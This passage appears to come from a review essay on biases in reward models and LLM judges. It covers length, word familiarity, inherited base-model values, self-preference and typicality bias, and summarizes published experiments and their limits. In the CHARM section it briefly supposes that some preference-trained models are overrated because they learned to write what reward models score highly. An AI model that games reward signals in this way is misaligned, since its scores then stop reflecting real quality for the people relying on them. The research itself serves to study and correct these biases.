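Length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to the predictions for held-out PRISM pairs as to those for training pairs. The reward models usually ranked a pair correctly without training on it if the preferred response was longer, but often had to memorize the pair if the preferred response was shorter. In a separate analysis of the models' internal representations, the most strongly memorized PRISM pairs also typically had a brief preferred response, sometimes just one word. The models generalized well to pairs in which the preferred response complied with the request, but had to memorize pairs in which the user preferred a refusal.

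These results are associations, so they don't establish what the reward models respond to. If longer answers are also more complete, for example, an effect of completeness may appear in a regression as an effect of length. The contributions also describe the network that predicts the scores, not the reward models. That network leaves 61% of the variance in PRISM's memorization scores unexplained. Some of this is probably noise, because each held-out probability is an average over only five models.

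Changing one feature at a time gives better evidence about causes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to make them longer, more vague, more flattering, more technical or more like a list. The model then rewrote each result without the added feature, so that both versions contained traces of rewriting. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgments per pair.

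Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three commercial language models used as judges, and found that the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Disagreement was above 50% for vague and technical answers but only about 15% for lists. The reward models scored lists highly, but people also liked them, so a strong response to a simple cue isn't always a mistake.

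The four reward models had trained on the same preference data. In a sample of these data, raters had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two contained one. For technical language, the figure was 54.4%. Training on these data could therefore have taught the models to reward both features. Further training on rewritten pairs, with the exaggerated version labeled as rejected, lowered the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

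Reward models don't all respond to length in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared incorrect solutions to math problems with normal and wordy versions of correct ones. Incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, normal correct ones 171 and wordy correct ones 477. An older reward model picked the correct solution more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length, picked the wordy version less often than the normal one.

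### Common words and their scores

One-word answers make it possible to test familiarity without the complications of longer text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published reward models by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Christian and colleagues repeated the procedure with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

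They then compared the rewards with how often each word occurs in written and spoken English. The table shows how many of the ten reward models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words:

| Prompt asks for | Frequency alone | After accounting for positive or negative meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, which explains much of the effect for "best" but not the effect for "worst", where negative words are the better answers. Christian and colleagues compare the pattern with the mere-exposure effect in psychology, people's tendency to like what they have often encountered. They suggest that the pretrained model's probabilities may carry over into the reward, but did not test this. Common words might also be better answers, because a reader understands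 "war" more easily than an obscure synonym.

The rewards reflected more than likelihood. When Christian and colleagues ranked tokens by their probability under fine-tuned language models, common words such as "The" and "A" ranked near the top, whereas the highest rewards went to words such as "love" and "freedom". One Gemma-based reward model also gave a very high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own. Familiarity is therefore only one influence on the score, and the number of models with a significant effect doesn't measure how large that influence is.

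### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of leakage in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with either agency, such as "success" and "skills", or communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across 54 versions of the prompt, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

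The same differences appeared in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models, both before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. To compare the two models over the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues treated the log-ratio of their probabilities as an implicit reward. A plain log-ratio gave extreme scores to meaningless tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

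½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Suppose a meaningless token has probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹, and "Freedom" has 0.25 and 0.60. The plain log-ratio is 6.9 nats for the meaningless token and 0.88 for "Freedom". After weighting, the scores are about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.37. With the actual probabilities from a small model of each family, "Freedom" had the highest score of all. "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from one to 70 billion parameters.

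To separate the effect of the base model from that of the preference data, Christian and colleagues then trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model with identical settings on the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two models' rankings was widest at the start and narrowed early in training, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, before it had closed.

Experiments on a second data set varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even then, models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and those built on Gemma. Two reward models from another group also showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

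These results show that the base model can affect a reward even when the preference data are the same. They don't show that either reward model is wrong, because there is no correct answer to whether love or freedom is the greatest thing. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, in language models trained on preferences, the base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback data or training method.

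### Text typical of one language model

A whole response can also be familiar because it resembles the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues tested whether rewards rise with this resemblance. For 4,800 responses to users' requests, they took the following steps:

1. Calculate the log-likelihood of the response under one language model and divide it by the response's length in bytes.
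2. Subtract the median of the same figure for nine other language models. A response that all ten models find equally easy to predict then scores about zero.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the result and the reward.

They repeated this for ten language models and five reward models. The correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute size, but some were much stronger. The table shows six of the ten language models:

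| Text relatively likely under | AllenAI Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
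| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |

All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B. The highest correlation was 0.37, which, when squared, suggests that typicality accounts for about 14% of the variation in how that reward model ranks responses. The average correlation corresponds to about 1%.

Skywork Qwen 8B started from Qwen 3 8B, but its rewards correlated more strongly with resemblance to Llama 3.1 8B, so simple inheritance from the base model doesn't explain the pattern. Some of the correlation may reflect quality instead. A strong language model's likelihood divided by a weak one's can rank responses fairly well, and subtracting the median log-likelihood of other models gives a similar log-ratio. But Gemma 3 12B, one of the newer and larger models in the test, had correlations close to zero, so a model's strength can't be the whole explanation.

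Fein and colleagues also pooled responses to different prompts, although Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. If a reward model gives high scores to answers about code, for example, and Qwen predicts code unusually well, the reward model's scores will correlate with how well Qwen predicts the answers, even if the reward model ignores style. The correlations remained significant when they changed the set of language models and the way they corrected for length, but neither change rules out this explanation.

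### Reward models and their own relatives

*RewardBench 2* (2025) ranks the responses to each prompt separately, which avoids comparing scores across prompts. The test used responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and compared reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own base model, or from close relatives, slightly higher than the other groups did. Since all the reward models scored the same responses, differences in quality between the eight language models can't explain this.

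The effect remained among reward models trained on the same preference data. But the data also mattered. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which included some responses written by Tulu itself, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on another data set did. A preference for a familiar source can therefore come from the base model, the preference data, or both.

These comparisons can't show which reward models overrate a source, because they include no outside measure of its quality. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from anonymous language models. Average scores from five reward models correlated strongly with these ratings, but some language models scored far too high, including Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, which sometimes outscored much stronger models. The overrated models had all trained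 on preferences, so they may have learned to write what reward models score highly, whether or not it was familiar from the reward models' own training.

To correct the error, Zhu and colleagues added a constant to the scores of the overrated model's responses so that the model's win rate against GPT-4o mini matched the rate implied by the human ratings. This correction is like subtracting a source term from a log-ratio. They then used the corrected scores to relabel pairs of responses to 20,000 prompts, and trained each reward model further on those pairs. One Skywork reward model's accuracy on chat questions rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the uncorrected labels raised it only to 68.9%. Accuracy barely improved for the reward model that had overrated Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO the least.

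## Do human and model raters prefer predictable text?

A perfectly estimated density ratio reproduces the preferences of the raters who sorted the data. If they approve of familiar answers more often than of equally good unfamiliar ones, the exact reward will be higher for familiar answers, and more data won't remove this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about rewards learned from preferences. Reward models give higher scores to common words, but that tendency could come from the base model instead of the raters. Many raters are now language models, because they are cheaper than people.

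### Typicality bias in human preferences

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the term typicality bias for people's tendency to favor familiar text. They expect it because of the mere-exposure effect, and because people tend to find easily processed statements more truthful. Their model of a rater's reward is

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how well response y does the task, π_ref is the probability a base model assigns to y, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is positive, raters prefer the more probable of two equally useful responses.

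They estimated α from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness:

1. Pair up responses to the same prompt that have the same correctness rating. This gives 6,874 pairs.
2. Calculate each response's average log-probability per token under a base model.
3. Fit a Bradley–Terry model that predicts which response people rated more helpful from the difference between these averages. The coefficient is α.

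The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. At 0.57, a response that leads by one nat per token has a 64% chance of being the more helpful one. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for the difference in correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

*Verbalized Sampling* then puts this reward into the formula for the best possible model, from which DPO also starts. The extra term multiplies π_ref by π_ref^(α/β), so the optimal model is proportional to

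π_ref^γ · exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the trained model tells them 66%, 24% and 11% of the time. An implicit reward can't correct this shift toward the most likely joke. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes that model's own tendencies, but the α log π_ref term remains because it is part of the reward that the raters' choices reflect.

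Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same answer every time. Their formula uses the total log-likelihood of a response, but they estimated α using the average log-likelihood per token. If every joke has 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 for the average corresponds to 0.0057 for the total. With β at 0.1, γ is then 1.06, and the three jokes keep almost the same probabilities (51%, 30% and 19%). Using 0.57 directly would make γ 6.7, and the model would tell the first joke 97% of the time. The measured bias is clearly different from zero, but at these settings it is too small to explain a model that always tells the same joke.

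Mode collapse isn't universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models produce output that is more varied than the target data, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much diversity.

### Why a correlation is not yet a bias

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality because some are clearer, and clear writing is often easier to predict. Suppose clear answers average −1.0 nats per token and muddled ones −1.6, and raters prefer a clear answer to a muddled one 59% of the time. Even if these raters don't care about familiarity, the regression gives an α of log(0.59/0.41)/0.6, or about 0.61, which lies between the two published estimates.

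The HelpSteer analysis therefore holds correctness fixed, but not quality. A broader test in the same paper, which holds neither fixed, measured how often five base models gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7% across four preference data sets. It was only 52% to 56% on the summaries of Reddit posts, which people had rated. GPT-4 had labeled one of the other sets, so not all of the results reflect human preferences.

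An experimenter could separate a preference for predictable text from a judgment of quality by changing how predictable a text is without making it better or worse. Another option is to have several raters judge the same texts. Higher quality should raise a text's score with all of them, so a difference between raters is harder to attribute to quality.

### Model judges and low-perplexity text

Researchers can measure how familiar a text is to a model judge by using the probabilities the judge assigns to it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two responses and a person's vote. They had language models pick the better response, showing each pair in both orders. They grouped the pairs by the difference between the two responses' perplexity under the judge, and compared the judge's choices in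 each group with the human votes.

Four of the six open models in the main test (two Vicuna models, Koala and a Pythia-based assistant) favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. The exceptions were Dolly and StableLM. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which wrote none of the responses, also favored low perplexity more than people did.

At a given difference in perplexity, the same four judges chose their own responses about as often as those of other models. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output, is mainly a preference for familiar text. But they couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so their explanation remains untested for the judge with the strongest self-preference of the eight they tested for it. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when people preferred its response, and 42.5% of the time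 when they preferred the other one.

The human votes are an imperfect control for quality. If people have a typicality bias too, the comparison measures only how much stronger the judge's bias is. Random human votes can also make a judge look biased. Suppose people and a judge both favor the more predictable response in a group 80% of the time, but a third of the human votes are random. The human figure then drops to 70%, and the judge appears to favor predictable responses more than people do.

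### Does familiarity explain self-preference?

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge the same responses to 194 prompts. No model judged its own responses. On average, a family's responses got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges. Views of quality that all four judges share cancel out in this comparison.

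Same-family responses were also more predictable to the judge. Their log-likelihood averaged −0.69 nats per token, compared with −1.38 for responses from other families, so each token was about twice as probable. In a regression with controls for quality, style and length, belonging to the judge's family raised a response's odds of winning by 35%. When Awuni and colleagues added the difference in log-likelihood to the regression, the increase fell to 12%, a 61% reduction in the family effect on the log-odds scale.

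They warn that this is not a causal share, because a common cause could make a response both more predictable to a related judge and more highly rated by it. A judge might recognize a real merit that the other judges miss. They also asked people to compare some of the pairs, and adding these human verdicts to the regression barely changed the family effect. But this check didn't include likelihood, so it can't show whether the preference for predictable responses is a mistake.

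Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks whose answers a program can check. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, each judge decided whether a piece of code passes a given test. Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that the code had failed, which holds correctness on each test fixed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own code by the rate at which it wrongly passed code from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

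To test the familiarity explanation, they sorted the outputs by perplexity under each of nine open models and calculated the ratio within each quarter. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be 1 among outputs with similar perplexity. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The ratios for the higher quarters are unreliable because few of a judge's own outputs fall there.

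The coding result is evidence that self-preference has another cause. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't, so recognition may be part of that cause. The HealthBench ratio of 1.03 is much weaker evidence, because it is close to 1 and a majority vote of five model judges was used in place of correct answers. A quarter of all outputs also covers a range of perplexities, so a judge's own outputs may still be more predictable than the others in that quarter.

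Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten language models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences instead of generating text. Each model did this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections without being told which model had made them. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time.

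Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. After Chae and colleagues controlled for how strict each judge was and how well each model's selections scored overall, the advantage was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that hardly distinguished between selections (at least 81% of each judge's ratings on each criterion were one of two adjacent scores). Chae and colleagues argue that a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it, so familiarity doesn't appear to contribute substantially to self-preference in this setting.

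A further experiment paired selections that the judge had previously rated about equally and labeled them as the judge's own or another model's. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points relative to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Familiarity can't explain this shift, because the same selections appeared under both labels.

But Chae and colleagues did not measure perplexity. Every selection consisted of sentences from the same list in random order, so a judge may have found its own selections hardly more predictable than the others. Their result is evidence against a broad preference for familiar ideas, but it doesn't contradict the finding that judges favor familiar wording.

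### Correct answers in two languages

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether perplexity explains why many judges favor English. Their judges compared a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. Within each test condition, the correct answer was always in the same language, which kept correctness from varying along with language.

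The correlation between a judge's preference for an answer and the answer's relative perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. When two answers had the same relative perplexity, the judge still tended to favor English over Chinese. Adding language to the regression improved its predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

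Even this modest correlation may not reflect bias. If a model can correctly name the capital of Peru, it will assign that answer a high probability, and the answer also deserves to be chosen because it is correct. However, Zhou and colleagues had to use GPT-4.1 to rewrite the answers in each judge's style before calculating perplexity, and they note that noise from this step may make perplexity look less important than it is.

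### Does training change writing and taste together?

If post-training makes a model's writing more predictable and also gives it a taste for predictable writing, a model judge would reward the very change that training caused. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of seven-billion-parameter models whose developers released a version from each training stage. They used each version both as a writer and as a judge:

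1. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts.
2. The base model of the other family measured how surprising the stories were, in nats per token. Lower surprise means more predictable text.
3. Each version judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Its preference was the probability it gave to the answer "A" or "B", averaged over both orders.
4. A regression estimated how this probability changes with the difference in surprise, at equal length. For this step, the base model of the family that wrote the stories measured surprise.

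The slopes in the table are for the question of which story is better. A negative slope means that the judge prefers the more predictable story:

| Family | Training stage | Surprise of its own stories | Slope as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | Base | 1.92 | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 | SFT | 1.74 | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 | DPO | 1.78 | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 | Final | 1.77 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr | Base | 2.11 | +0.024 |
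| Zephyr | SFT | 1.58 | +0.023 |
| Zephyr | DPO (final) | 1.60 | +0.076 |

Training made the writing more predictable in both families, and nearly all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. In a separate measurement, stories from later stages were also increasingly familiar to each family's final model relative to its own base model, and this increase continued through DPO. Part of the increase came from a general chatbot style, since many of the same stories were also familiar to the other family's trained model.

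The judges' preferences hardly changed. OLMo-2's final judge had a slope of −0.069, and the two stories in each pair it judged differed by 0.40 nats per token on average. It was therefore 2.8 percentage points more likely to pick the more predictable story in a typical pair than it would be if the two stories were equally surprising. For the base judge, the difference was 2.3 points. Zephyr's final judge leaned toward less predictable stories, but its slope was not significantly different from zero.

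With only ten prompts, the true change could be somewhat larger. The 95% confidence interval extends to an increase of 2.7 points for an average pair and about five points for the pairs that differ most. The models in both families are also small by current standards, so larger judges might behave differently.

Nik Khah and Bahreini first tested whether each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. All the judges passed when asked which story was better, but every trained judge failed when asked which was more creative. The fine-tuned version of Zephyr picked the scrambled words as more creative 87% of the time, so it can't have had a general preference for predictable text.

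This design doesn't hold quality fixed. Every pair contained stories from two different training stages, and the later story was usually more predictable and may also have been better. When Nik Khah and Bahreini added the difference in stage to the regression, the slope of OLMo-2's final judge changed from −0.069 to +0.011. They therefore claim only that training didn't produce a large shift toward predictable writing, and make no claim about whether the judges like or dislike it.

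### Attempts to change predictability alone

To settle the question, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of equally good stories that differed in predictability. Zephyr's final model wrote all of them. They tried three methods, and scored four pairs from each of two methods for coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which story was which:

| Method | Average increase in surprise | Stories meant to be less predictable | Comparison stories |
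|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an improbable story | −0.03 | not scored | not scored |
| Make word choice more random | 0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Pair ordinary stories that happen to differ | 0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking a model for several responses with their probabilities had no measurable effect on predictability. Zhang and colleagues had found that this method makes a model's output more varied, but a varied set of stories can still consist of predictable ones.

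The other two methods worked but damaged some of the stories. In one story, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, "hasn't existed for centuries". Across both methods, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. They did not run a model judge on these pairs, because a judge that chose the predictable stories might have been choosing the better ones. The sample is tiny, and four of the pairs were deliberately extreme, but it shows how easily a test of whether raters prefer predictable text can end up measuring quality instead.

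A 2020 paper by Hugh Zhang and others, which Nik Khah and Bahreini cite, found that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range. Very unlikely text is often incoherent, and very likely text tends to be repetitive. A language model trained with a bonus for likely responses also produced repetitive text.

A single coefficient such as α can't describe a relationship that rises and then falls. Suppose quality peaks at a log-probability of −1.2 nats per token and raters care only about quality. Raters will prefer the more predictable responses in a data set that ranges from −2.0 to −1.4, making α positive, but the less predictable ones in a data set that ranges from −1.0 to −0.4, making α negative. A positive estimate from ordinary answers doesn't show that people would like extremely predictable text. A better test would need stories that are less predictable but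 still coherent. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest getting them from a stronger model or from human authors and having people rate their quality separately.
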